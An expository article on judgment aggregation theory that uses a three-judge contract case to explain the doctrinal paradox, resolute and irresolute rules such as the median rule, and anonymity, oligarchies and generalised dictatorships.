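# Resolute and Irresolute, Anonymous and Non-Anonymous Rules in Judgment Aggregation

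## What a judgment aggregation rule takes in and gives out

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into group judgments. Juries, expert panels, company boards and courts with several judges all face this task, and economists, philosophers, legal scholars, political scientists and computer scientists have worked on it. The task is difficult because a group that takes a majority vote on each proposition can contradict itself, even when each member's judgments are consistent.

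### Three judges and a contract

In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Legal doctrine makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a binding contract (proposition p) and the defendant broke it (proposition q), so liability amounts to "p and q". Judge 1 believes both propositions. Judge 2 believes there was a contract but no breach. Judge 3 believes the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges, but that there was no binding contract.

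| | p (contract) | q (breach) | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each judge's views are logically consistent. Yet if the court follows the majority in every column, it declares that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because judges 1 and 2 accept p and judges 1 and 3 accept q, but only judge 1 accepts both, so the majority rejects the conjunction.

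A real court would avoid the contradiction by not voting on everything. In *The One and the Many*, a study of appellate courts, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) distinguish two ways of reaching a verdict. If the judges vote on the outcome of the case, the defendant wins two to one, but if they vote on each issue and combine the results as the doctrine requires, the defendant loses. They call this divergence the doctrinal paradox. They think neither method is always better, and recommend that the judges discuss which one to use and then hold a "metavote" on it.

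### Judgment sets, profiles and rules

To find out whether another procedure does better than majority voting, we need a description of procedures in general. The model now in use goes back to *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), and later writers have refined it. The version here closely follows *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016).

An *agenda* is the finite set of propositions that the group must judge, and it contains the negation of each of its members. A double negation counts as the original proposition, so the agenda stays finite. The court's agenda is {p, not p, q, not q, p and q, not (p and q)}. A *judgment set* is the set of agenda propositions that an individual or the group accepts. Judge 3 rejects p, which counts as accepting "not p", so judge 3's judgment set is {not p, q, not (p and q)}. Listing p and "not p" separately makes it possible to describe a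 group that, unlike the judges in the table, accepts neither and so leaves the question open.

A judgment set is *complete* if it contains at least one of each proposition and its negation. It is *complement-free* if it never contains both, and *consistent* if all its propositions can be true together. Consistency is stronger than complement-freeness. The court's majority outcome, {p, q, not (p and q)}, has exactly one member from each pair on the agenda, so it is complete and complement-free, but it is inconsistent because "not (p and q)" is false whenever p and q are both true. A judgment set that is both complete and consistent is *rational*. With three pairs on the agenda, there are eight ways to choose one proposition from each, and only four are rational, one for each combination of truth values for p and q.

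In their 2002 paper, List and Pettit call a set "consistent" when it is merely complement-free, and they separately require deductive closure, meaning that the set contains every agenda proposition it entails. Together, these requirements imply consistency in the sense used here, because an inconsistent set entails everything, so a deductively closed one would contain both p and "not p".

A *profile* is a list (J₁, …, Jₙ) that gives one judgment set for each of the n individuals. An *aggregation rule* F assigns an outcome F(J₁, …, Jₙ) to every profile of rational judgment sets. In the simplest case the outcome is a single collective judgment set. Majority voting, for instance, is the rule

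F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {all agenda propositions that more than n/2 individuals accept}.

A rule therefore requires rational judgments as input, but its output need not be rational. List and Pettit admit that few real people hold complete and consistent views on everything before them. They argue that the assumption nevertheless makes negative results stronger, since if even rational judgments cause problems, less rational ones will too.

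When n is odd, exactly one of p and "not p" has more than half the votes, so the majority outcome is always complete and complement-free. When n is even, a tied vote can leave both out. The majority outcome can also be inconsistent, though this is rare for the court. Three judges with four rational judgment sets to choose from can produce 64 profiles, and the majority outcome is inconsistent in only six of them. Those six are all the same table with the judges' rows reordered.

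List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives a practical and a philosophical reason for a group to avoid inconsistent judgments: they cannot guide action, and a group that holds them cannot justify its decisions to those who contest them. He finds the case for completeness weaker, although an agenda often consists of the very questions that somebody has to settle.

### What a group might ask of a rule

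Majority voting can violate consistency, but it has other desirable properties, and much of the theory is about which of them a consistent rule could keep. Social choice theorists call such properties axioms, and four of them recur throughout the subject.

*Independence* requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on who accepts that proposition. A group might want this so that it can settle each question by a vote on that question alone. *Neutrality* requires that if exactly the same individuals accept two propositions in a profile, the group accept both or reject both, so that every proposition faces the same test. Many authors call the combination of independence and neutrality systematicity. *Monotonicity* requires that additional support for an accepted proposition never cause the group to reject it. Without this property, a judge who switched to accepting a finding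 could cause the group to reject it. *Unanimity preservation* requires that if all individuals hold the same judgment set, the group adopt it, since there is no disagreement to resolve.

Majority voting has all four properties, but voting on p and q separately and deriving the verdict on "p and q" by logic violates independence. In the three-judge example, this rule makes the court accept "p and q", though only judge 1 accepts it. If judges 2 and 3 come to reject both p and q, judge 1 is still the only one to accept "p and q", but the court now rejects p, q and "p and q". The court's verdict on "p and q" has changed even though no judge has changed their judgment on it.

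Endriss states the unanimity condition in a stronger form, under which the group must accept any proposition that everybody accepts. An example from List and Pettit shows the difference. Three employees must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, and they agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so issue-by-issue voting commits them to a sacrifice that none of them supports. This violates the stronger condition but not unanimity preservation, which does not apply because the three judgment sets differ. For independent rules, the two conditions are equivalent. If everybody accepts a proposition, an independent rule must treat it as it would if everybody held the same judgment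 set containing it, and unanimity preservation ensures that the group accepts it in that case.

An independent rule can also be described fully and compactly by listing the *winning coalitions* for each proposition. A winning coalition for a proposition is a set of individuals such that the group accepts the proposition whenever they all accept it and everyone else rejects it. In majority voting among three judges, any two judges, or all three, form a winning coalition for every proposition.

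Endriss shows that the axioms then become statements about coalitions. An independent rule is monotonic if a winning coalition still wins when it gains members. If the agenda has at least two logically independent propositions, the rule is neutral when the same coalitions win for every proposition. Completeness and complement-freeness together mean that, however the individuals divide over a proposition p, either those who accept p win for p or the rest win for "not p", but never both. Consistency is harder to express this way because it depends on how the winning coalitions for several propositions fit together.

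A *minimally inconsistent set* is an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. The majority outcome {p, q, not (p and q)} is an example. Removing "not (p and q)" leaves p and q, which are both true if there was a contract and a breach, as judge 1 believes. Removing q leaves two propositions that judge 2 accepts, and removing p leaves two that judge 3 accepts. Each judge rejects only one of the three propositions, and each rejects a different one, so every proposition gets two votes out of three.

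List points out that the same construction works on any agenda with a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. If three equal groups of individuals each reject a different proposition in the set and accept all the others, every proposition in the set gets at least two thirds of the votes. The employees' case has this form. Its set consists of the three premises, which get two votes each, and the refusal of the sacrifice, which gets all three. Majorities cannot accept both propositions in a minimally inconsistent pair, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would then hold inconsistent judgments.

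### Rankings as judgments

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described a puzzle with the same structure. One individual ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Majorities of two to one then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which forms a cycle.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a sequel, compares their theorem with earlier work on preferences. To turn rankings into judgments, it takes as the agenda all propositions of the form "x is better than y". If nobody is indifferent between alternatives, the negation of "x is better than y" is "y is better than x", so three alternatives give six propositions in three pairs. A set of these propositions counts as consistent if it respects the usual conditions on a ranking, above all transitivity, which requires anyone who puts x above y and y above z to put x above z.

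| | x better than y | y better than z | z better than x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Individual 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Individual 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Again there are eight ways to choose one proposition from each pair. Six are the possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. The majority outcome is a cycle, so it is complete, complement-free and inconsistent. It is also minimally inconsistent, since any two of its three propositions can hold together in a ranking. Every individual accepts two of these three propositions, as every judge does in the court case.

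The reverse translation works less well. One can treat each rational judgment set as an alternative and ask the group to choose among them, but, as List and Pettit observe, an individual's judgment set then shows only which alternative they rank first. The profile does not include how judge 2 would rank the views of judges 1 and 3.

### Where the theory came from

Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, counts Condorcet as the field's distant precursor because he treated a preference as the acceptance of certain propositions and wrote that a majority could choose an "inconsistent system" of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* adds that the mathematician Poisson, in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca, in 1921, noticed similar problems. The modern literature starts with Kornhauser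 and Sager's work on courts, and Mongin traces the contract example to their 1993 article. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem threatens any group that judges on the basis of reasons, whether or not a legal doctrine binds it, and named it the "discursive dilemma". In 2002, List and Pettit introduced the formal model and proved that, on an agenda like the court's, no rule can treat individuals alike, satisfy independence and neutrality, and always return a rational judgment set.

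Mongin objects that generalizing the doctrinal paradox into the discursive dilemma changed the problem. In his view, the doctrinal paradox is a clash between two methods of reaching a verdict, whereas the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one collective judgment set. List and Pettit's 2004 paper presents a legal doctrine as another proposition for the judges to vote on, and Mongin doubts that it is one.

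In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) question how far the demand for coherent reasons extends. They imagine three friends choosing between a rib house and a bistro. Two want to go by quality, and two think the rib house has the better food, yet two prefer the bistro, one of them only because it is close by. Here too, the reasons that majorities accept support one outcome, the rib house, while most of the group prefers the other, and the friends should simply go to the bistro. The example is persuasive for matters of taste, where each person has the last word on what she prefers, but it does not help a court, whose judges disagree about what happened and what the law requires.

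The court still needs a verdict, and it can make the majority outcome rational by reversing any one of its three decisions. Accepting "p and q" gives judge 1's judgment set, rejecting q gives judge 2's, and rejecting p gives judge 3's. A rule might return all three sets as tied outcomes. Or it might return just one, either because of the judgments it contains or because of which judge holds it. We can therefore ask of any aggregation rule whether it always returns one outcome or sometimes several, and whether it treats the individuals alike.

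## One outcome or several: resolute and irresolute rules

A *resolute rule* returns exactly one collective judgment set for every profile. An *irresolute rule* returns a nonempty set of collective judgment sets, which the group reads as tied outcomes. Let R be the set of all rational judgment sets on the agenda. Both kinds of rule take as input a profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) whose entries all belong to R, and they differ in what they return:

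- For a resolute rule, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is one set of propositions from the agenda.
- For an irresolute rule, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is a nonempty set of members of R.

On the court's agenda, R has four members: accept everything (p, q and "p and q"), accept only p, accept only q, and reject everything. An irresolute rule can return any of the 15 nonempty combinations of these four.

A tie between judgment sets is different from one judgment set that leaves a question open. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two individuals and two unrelated propositions. Both individuals accept p, but only one accepts q. A majority vote returns only the judgment set {p}, which contains no judgment on q. An irresolute rule can instead return both {p, q} and {p, not q}. Each set settles q, but the group still has to choose between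 them. It cannot combine them, because the combined set would contain both q and "not q".

Lang and colleagues treat a resolute rule as an irresolute rule that never produces a tie, so any definition for irresolute rules also covers resolute rules with rational outcomes.

### Whether the definition requires rational outcomes

Authors differ on whether the definition of a rule should require rational outcomes. Endriss lets a resolute rule return any subset of the agenda and treats completeness and consistency as axioms that a rule may violate. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) also puts no constraint on the outcome in its basic definition. Lang and colleagues include both requirements in the definition, as the definition of irresolute rules above does, so every outcome is rational. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), which extends the theory to modal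 logic, does the same for resolute rules.

The choice affects how theorems are stated. In Endriss's version of List and Pettit's 2002 theorem, no rule for an agenda containing p, q and "p and q" is anonymous, neutral, independent, complete and consistent. If the definition of a rule already requires rational outcomes, the theorem needs only three axioms: no resolute rule is anonymous, neutral and independent. The longer version makes it clear that a group might keep the other four properties by giving up completeness and leaving some propositions undecided. The shorter version is easier to remember but obscures this option, because the stricter definition doesn't count such a procedure as a rule.

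Endriss treats majority voting as a rule that violates consistency, whereas Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, requires rational outcomes and therefore calls it a partial rule, defined only for profiles with a consistent majority outcome. She concludes from the impossibility theorems that one must give up either resoluteness or *universal domain*, the requirement that a rule handle every profile of rational judgment sets. She would rather give up resoluteness, because a group can seldom guarantee what kind of profile its members will produce.

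That conclusion is too strong. A rule that always copies judge 1's judgment set is resolute, handles every profile and never returns an irrational outcome. The theorems exclude rules with these three properties only by adding further axioms, such as anonymity and independence, and a group could give up one of those. Allowing ties does not by itself make independence easy to keep. Lang and colleagues examine ten irresolute rules and report that all ten are anonymous and violate independence.

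### The median rule and the three judges

One of those ten, the *median rule*, returns every rational judgment set that has the fewest disagreements with the individuals in total. The number of disagreements between two rational judgment sets, d(J, J′), is the number of questions on which they differ, where a proposition and its negation make up one question. Mathematicians call it the Hamming distance. The rule is then

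F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {all J in R for which d(J, J₁) + … + d(J, Jₙ) is smallest}.

It has many names in the literature. Endriss calls it the generalized Kemeny rule because, on an agenda of rankings, it coincides with a voting rule that Kemeny proposed in 1959.

For the court there are four candidates to compare with three judges:

| Possible outcome | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total disagreements |
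|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reject everything | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three candidates tie, and the median rule returns all of them. They are the judgment sets of the three judges.

Whole judgment sets can tie even when an odd number of judges rules out a tied vote on any single proposition. The inconsistent majority outcome has three disagreements with the judges, one on each question. Each of the three tied outcomes reverses one majority decision, which adds one disagreement because every vote was two to one. Rejecting everything reverses two decisions and so adds two disagreements. If one majority had been larger than the others, reversing it would have added more disagreements, and fewer outcomes would have tied.

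One can also define the median rule by counting votes. If the agenda has m questions, a rational judgment set J answers all of them, so comparing J with the judgments of the n individuals gives a combined nm agreements and disagreements. Minimizing disagreements therefore maximizes agreements, and the rule selects the rational judgment sets whose propositions have the most votes in total. In the court's case nm is 9. Accepting only p, for example, collects two votes for p, one for "not q" and two for "not (p and q)", which makes five agreements and leaves four disagreements.

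### Refinements

A rule F *refines* a rule G if, for every profile, all of F's outcomes are also outcomes of G. Every irresolute rule refines the rule that returns all of R for every profile, which is anonymous but useless. Two rules can be incomparable, meaning that neither refines the other.

A *resolute refinement* of an irresolute rule breaks the rule's ties by always returning exactly one of its outcomes. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) describes a simple method, which is to rank all rational judgment sets in advance and return the tied outcome that ranks highest.

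A rule can have many resolute refinements. In 58 of the court's 64 possible profiles, the median rule returns the majority outcome alone, since any other judgment set would reverse a majority and add disagreements. The other six profiles differ only in which judge holds which judgment set, and all produce the three-way tie. A resolute refinement must pick one of three outcomes in each of these six, so there are 3⁶, or 729, of them. All 729 agree with majority voting whenever the majority outcome is consistent. Only three are anonymous, because an anonymous rule must pick the same outcome in all six tied profiles.

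### Restating the axioms for sets of outcomes

Most axioms in judgment aggregation come from the study of resolute rules, while most of the specific rules proposed are irresolute. Slavkovik calls this "somewhat paradoxical" in her lecture notes. It creates a practical difficulty, because an axiom about the group's judgment on a proposition assumes that there is only one. When outcomes tie, a proposition may belong to all of them, none of them, or only some, and the original axiom does not cover the last case.

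Slavkovik's doctoral thesis, *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems* (2012), proposes that an axiom restated for irresolute rules must at least agree with the original wherever the rule returns a single outcome. Several versions of an axiom usually meet this standard, since it doesn't constrain profiles where the rule returns tied outcomes.

Anonymity requires, for resolute and irresolute rules alike, that the result stay the same when individuals exchange judgment sets. The median rule satisfies it because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If judges 1 and 3 exchange judgment sets, the same three outcomes still tie.

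Unanimity preservation requires that if all individuals hold the same judgment set, that set is the only outcome. The stronger condition, that the group accept any proposition everybody accepts, has two versions. *Strong unanimity* requires the proposition to be in every tied outcome, and *weak unanimity* requires it to be in at least one.

A profile from Lang and colleagues shows how much these can differ. Three individuals all accept p. The agenda also contains three conditionals of the form "if p, then q or r", each with its own pair of options in place of q and r. The first individual accepts all the conditionals and only the first option in each pair. The second accepts all the conditionals and only the second option. The third rejects all the conditionals and all the options. Majorities therefore accept p and every conditional but reject every option, which produces three contradictions.

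The median rule can remove the three inconsistencies in two ways, each of which adds three disagreements. The first is to reject p, which removes all three at once because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. This adds one disagreement for each person who accepts p. The second is to keep p and make one change per conditional, either to the conditional itself or to one of its two options. Each change reverses a two-to-one vote and so adds one disagreement. There are 27 ways to do this, so the rule returns 28 tied outcomes, of which 27 accept p and one rejects it. Weak unanimity holds in this profile and strong unanimity fails. With a fourth conditional of the same kind, keeping p would add four disagreements, and the only outcome would reject p, which everybody accepts. The median rule thus violates both conditions.

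The difference between the two versions also matters to a group that plans to break ties. If a rule satisfies strong unanimity, so does every refinement of it, because a proposition that belongs to all the outcomes belongs to whichever one the group selects. A refinement can violate weak unanimity even if the original rule satisfies it. If everybody accepts two propositions, weak unanimity allows one tied outcome to contain the first and another to contain the second, with no outcome containing both, so selecting a single outcome leaves out at least one of them.

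Lang and colleagues' monotonicity condition requires that if a proposition is in every outcome, it remain in every outcome when an individual switches from rejecting it to accepting it and changes nothing else. In her lecture notes, Slavkovik mentions two alternatives that she regards as weaker. One requires that a proposition in at least one outcome stay in at least one after such a switch, and the other that the number of outcomes containing it not fall.

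She is not quite right about either alternative. The first is equivalent to the original version when outcomes are rational. Suppose p is in at least one outcome, and extra support for p removes it from all of them. Then "not p" is in every outcome after the switch. Reversing the switch adds support for "not p", so by the original version "not p" must stay in every outcome, which contradicts the assumption that p was in one. The counting version does not follow from the original. If two tied outcomes both accept p, and extra support for p leaves only one of them, fewer outcomes accept p than before, even though every remaining outcome accepts it.

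The median rule passes all three tests. When a judge switches to accepting a proposition, every judgment set that contains it has one fewer disagreement with the judges, and every other judgment set has one more. In the three-judge example, suppose judge 2 switches to rejecting p and so rejects everything. Of the three tied outcomes, only the one that accepts just q contains "not p", so it becomes the sole outcome.

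Independence is the hardest axiom to restate. Slavkovik's thesis gives two versions, both of which compare two profices in which the same individuals accept a given proposition. The stricter version requires that the outcomes of the two profiles can be paired one to one so that paired outcomes agree on the proposition. A rule violates this version if it returns two outcomes in one profile and one in the other, even if all three outcomes accept the proposition, which seems too strict. The milder version requires only that if all outcomes in one profile agree on the proposition, all outcomes in the other give the same judgment on it. Whether a proposition is in all, some or none of the outcomes must then depend only on who accepts it.

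The median rule violates even the milder version. In an example from the thesis, one judge accepts everything and the other two reject everything, and the only outcome is to reject everything. In the three-judge example, too, only one judge accepts "p and q", yet one of the three tied outcomes accepts it.

In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, Lang and colleagues reserve independence for resolute rules and propose a weaker condition, *agenda separability*, that also allows ties. It applies when an agenda divides into two logically unconnected parts, so that any rational judgments on one are consistent with any on the other. Aggregating the whole agenda must then give the same result as aggregating each part separately and combining the outcomes in every possible way. If the court hears two unrelated contract cases, and the votes in each are those of the three-judge example, there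 should be three outcomes for each case and nine for the two together. Every independent resolute rule is separable, and so is the median rule, although it is not independent.

### Combining two groups

Some axioms, such as *reinforcement*, make full use of a rule's ability to return ties. Reinforcement requires that if a rule's results for two separate groups have at least one outcome in common, the rule must return exactly those common outcomes for the combined group. It requires nothing when the two results share no outcome, because a rule must always return at least one.

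Suppose a second panel of two judges considers the same contract. One accepts everything and the other accepts only p. Each of these two judgment sets has two disagreements with the panel in total, and the other two candidates have four each, so the median rule returns both judges' sets. Both are also among the first panel's three outcomes, so reinforcement requires the rule to return exactly these two when all five judges are combined. It does, because each has 4 + 2 = 6 disagreements, compared with 8 for accepting only q and 9 for rejecting everything.

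The same argument works in general because a judgment set's total disagreement with two groups combined is the sum of its totals for each group. If a judgment set has the lowest total in both groups, it also has the lowest total in their union, and any set that misses the minimum in either group has a higher total.

Breaking ties too early would lose this information. If the first panel had announced that it accepted only q, and the second that it accepted everything, nobody could tell from these announcements that the panels had two outcomes in common. Slavkovik's thesis notes that reinforcement is also useful in practice, because one can divide a very large group, aggregate the smaller profiles separately, and compare the results, which may remove the need to aggregate the whole profile.

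### Decisions and analysis

Whether a group should want one outcome or several depends on what it will do with the result. A court has to tell the defendant whether to pay, so it needs one answer rather than a list of three equally good ones. Slavkovik thinks resolute rules that handle every profile are clearly best for collective decisions.

An analyst may have good reason to keep ties. Lang and colleagues describe a commissioner who pays people to label photographs. Each worker judges whether a photograph shows Paris and whether the Eiffel Tower or the Triumphal Arch is visible. If two labellings have equal support, returning just one would make the evidence look more decisive than it is. A commissioner who sees both can ask more people. If the new answers favour only some of the tied labellings, a rule that satisfies reinforcement will narrow the tie.

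With a resolute rule, one can find the outcome by asking of each proposition in turn whether the group accepts it. With an irresolute rule, this method fails when outcomes tie. In the three-judge example, p, q, and "not (p and q)" each appear in some outcome, but no outcome contains all three. Endriss therefore asks whether any single outcome contains all the propositions in a given set.

The median rule gives the court's three tied outcomes the same standing, although two clear the defendant and one finds him liable. Counting them as votes would also be a mistake, because the number of outcomes on each side can depend on how many ways there are to repair an inconsistency, as with the 27 outcomes that accepted p and the one that rejected it. A court that uses the median rule therefore also needs a way to choose among tied outcomes, and here that choice decides whether the defendant pays.

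## Treating individuals alike: anonymity and the rules that lack it

The court could choose among its three tied outcomes by adopting the judgment set of its most senior judge. The defendant would then be liable if judge 1 were the most senior and not liable otherwise, although the views on the bench would be the same either way. *Anonymity* excludes such rules. A rule F is anonymous if

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(K₁, …, Kₙ)

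whenever (K₁, …, Kₙ) is a permutation of (J₁, …, Jₙ), meaning that it contains the same judgment sets in a different order.

### What an anonymous rule can take into account

The result of an anonymous rule depends only on how many individuals hold each judgment set. Reordering a profile never changes these numbers. Conversely, two profiles with the same numbers are permutations of each other, so an anonymous rule must give them the same result. The court's 64 possible profiles contain only 20 different combinations of judgment sets, so an anonymous rule for the court is defined by its results in 20 cases.

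These numbers can contain more information than the votes on each proposition. Suppose three people judge two unrelated propositions, a and b. In one profile, two of them accept both propositions and the third rejects both. In another, one person accepts both, one accepts only a, and one accepts only b. Each proposition gets two votes out of three in both profiles. The plurality-voter rule, which Endriss (2014) describes in *Representative-Voter Rules*, returns the most common judgment set. It accepts both propositions in the first profile and produces a three-way tie in the second. The rule is anonymous, but these different results show that it is not independent.

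An independent rule decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone. Endriss shows that such a rule is anonymous exactly when, for each proposition, either all coalitions of a given size are winning or none are. Suppose judges 1 and 2 form a winning coalition for p. If only they accept p, and judges 2 and 3 then exchange judgment sets, only judges 1 and 3 accept p. By anonymity the court still accepts p, so by independence judges 1 and 3 also form a winning coalition. Similar exchanges turn any coalition into any other of the same size. Conversely, if only a coalition's size determines whether it wins, exchanging judgment sets cannot change the result, because every proposition keeps the same number of supporters.

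Under an anonymous and independent rule, a larger coalition is not always more able to get a proposition accepted. For example, if the group accepts a proposition exactly when an odd number of people accept it, one more supporter can cause the group to reject it.

### From no dictator to anonymity

A *dictator* is an individual whose judgment set the group adopts in every profile. The weakest form of equal treatment rules out only dictators, so it still allows one judge to decide alone whether there was a contract and another to decide alone whether there was a breach. Nehring and Puppe therefore also consider *local dictators* in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010). An individual is a local dictator on p if the group accepts p exactly when that individual does. A dictator is a local dictator on every proposition, so a rule without local dictators has no dictator either.

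Anonymity is an even stronger condition. If judge 1 is a local dictator on p, the rule is not anonymous, because when judge 1 accepts p and judge 2 rejects it, exchanging their judgment sets changes the court's judgment on p.

*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2021) studies votes between two options and gives a condition that lies between the ban on local dictators and anonymity. Its main example has nine voters in three counties. Voters 1 to 3 live in the first county, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Suppose voters 1 to 5 support policy A and the other four support policy B. Policy A wins the first two counties and therefore the vote. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, A still has five supporters, but B wins the second and third counties and therefore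 the vote.

The rule is not anonymous, but no voter has a special position in it. For any two voters, one can relabel the electorate so that the first takes the second's place and no result ever changes, for instance by swapping two entire counties. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule with this property *equitable*. An equitable rule cannot have a local dictator, because every other voter would have to be one too, but it can let a minority decide. Four voters are enough in the county example. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that with n voters there are always equitable rules under which a group of about 2√n can decide, but none under which fewer than √n can.

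A suitable rule may exist under the weakest of these conditions but not under the strongest. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that combine rankings of at least five alternatives. If the number of voters is even, no anonymous rule both respects unanimity and gives voters no incentive to misreport, but some non-dictatorial rules do both.

### Oligarchies and vetoes

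A ban on dictators also allows rules under which a small group decides everything. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, define an *oligarchy* by a nonempty set of oligarchs and a default judgment set. The full group accepts a proposition in the default if at least one oligarch accepts it, and any other proposition only if all the oligarchs do. An oligarchy with a single oligarch is a dictatorship, so banning oligarchies also bans dictators.

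Anonymity allows an oligarchy if everybody is an oligarch. Suppose all three judges are oligarchs and the default is to reject everything. The court then accepts p, q or "p and q" only if all the judges do. The outcome of this *unanimity rule* is always rational, because the judges all accept "p and q" exactly when they all accept p and all accept q. The rule is also anonymous, because the outcome depends only on whether each proposition has three supporters. In the three-judge example, no proposition has three supporters, so the court rejects everything. This is the only rational judgment set that the median rule leaves out.

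*Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) has a similar result for groups that sort objects into categories. A junta rule places an object in a category whenever at least one junta member supports this, and it is anonymous only if everyone belongs to the junta.

The unanimity rule gives every judge a veto on the contract, the breach and the liability. In Nehring and Puppe's definition, an individual has a veto on p if the group rejects p whenever that individual does. A local dictator has a veto on both p and "not p". No judge is a local dictator under the unanimity rule, because no judge has a veto on the negations of these three propositions.

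A group that objects to vetoes therefore needs a separate condition. Dietrich and List propose *no individual veto power*, which requires the group to adopt any judgment set that all but one of its members hold. This condition implies unanimity preservation. It also excludes every oligarchy, because an oligarch who holds the default judgment set can block a different set that everyone else holds.

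With three or more individuals, the median rule satisfies both the veto condition and anonymity. If all but one hold the judgment set J, changing the answer to any question in J adds at least two disagreements and removes at most one, so J is the only outcome. A rule can also satisfy the veto condition without being anonymous. If one of four judges has two votes and the others have one each, any three judges have a majority of the five votes, so no single judge can block the rest.

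### Rules that treat individuals differently

That last procedure is a *weighted majority* rule. It gives each individual a number of votes and accepts a proposition if its supporters have more than half of the total. Suppose the four judges hold four different judgment sets:

| | Votes | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
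| Judge 3 | 1 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Judge 4 | 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Votes in favour | out of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The court accepts p and accepts q but rejects their conjunction, so unequal weights have not prevented the contradiction. If judges 1 and 4 swap judgment sets, p and q get two votes each, their conjunction gets one, and the court rejects all three propositions.

A rule that gives individuals unequal weights can still be anonymous. If three judges have 3, 2 and 2 votes, any two of them outvote the third, so the rule is the same as ordinary majority voting.

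The median rule can use weights too. If each disagreement with judge 1 counts twice, then in the four-judge profile, accepting everything, accepting only p, and accepting only q tie with seven weighted disagreements each, while rejecting everything has eight. After judges 1 and 4 exchange judgment sets, rejecting everything is the only outcome, with five weighted disagreements.

A group can also let different experts decide different propositions. In the original three-judge example, suppose judge 1 decides whether there was a contract (p), judge 2 decides whether there was a breach (q), and the verdict follows by logic. Judges 1 and 2 are then local dictators, though neither is a dictator. The court accepts p and rejects q, so the defendant is not liable. If judges 1 and 2 exchange judgment sets, the court accepts both propositions and the defendant is liable.

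The division of labour works because p and q are logically unconnected. If judge 2 decided on both the contract and the verdict, and judge 3 decided on the breach, the court would accept p, accept q, and reject "p and q".

For an *oligarchy with a default*, suppose judges 1 and 2 are the oligarchs and the default is to reject everything. Both accept p, but judge 2 rejects q, so the court accepts only p. If judges 2 and 3 swap judgment sets, the court accepts only q. The default has to suit the agenda. With judges 2 and 3 as oligarchs and "accept everything" as the default, the court would accept p because judge 2 does and q because judge 3 does, but reject "p and q" because neither accepts it.

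In the three-judge example, the court accepts everything under a *dictatorship* of judge 1. If judges 1 and 2 exchange judgment sets, it accepts only p. Endriss notes that, of the five conditions in List and Pettit's theorem, a dictatorship violates only anonymity. Later theorems replace anonymity with weaker conditions and show that, on some agendas, only dictatorships or oligarchies satisfy all the conditions.

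### Copying a different individual each time

A *generalised dictatorship* always copies some individual's judgment set, but which individual it copies may vary with the profile. For example, the court could adopt any judgment set that at least two judges share, and judge 1's if all three differ. In the three-judge example, the court would accept everything, but if judges 1 and 2 swapped judgment sets, it would accept only p, so the rule is not anonymous. Judge 1 is still not a dictator, because judges 2 and 3 prevail whenever they share a judgment set. Grandi (2014), in *Logical Frameworks for Multiagent Aggregation*, traces the idea to Cariani and colleagues, who in 2008 called such rules "rolling dictatorships".

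In *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*, by Grandi and Endriss, individuals answer a list of yes-or-no questions, and a logical formula, the *integrity constraint*, specifies which combinations of answers are rational. A rule respects a constraint if the group's answers satisfy it whenever every individual's answers do. Grandi and Endriss show that the generalised dictatorships are exactly the rules that respect every possible constraint.

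One half of the result is immediate, since a copied set of answers satisfies any constraint that all the individuals satisfy. For the other half, Grandi takes a rule that is not a generalised dictatorship and a profile in which the group's set of answers matches no individual's. For each individual, he picks one question on which that person and the group disagree. His constraint requires that at least one individual's answer to the question picked for them holds. Each person satisfies the constraint through their own answer, but the group violates it because it disagrees with all of these answers.

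In the three-judge example, the unanimity rule rejects both p and q, so its outcome differs from the judgments of judges 1 and 2 on p and from that of judge 3 on q. The construction therefore gives the constraint "p or q", which every judge satisfies but the court does not.

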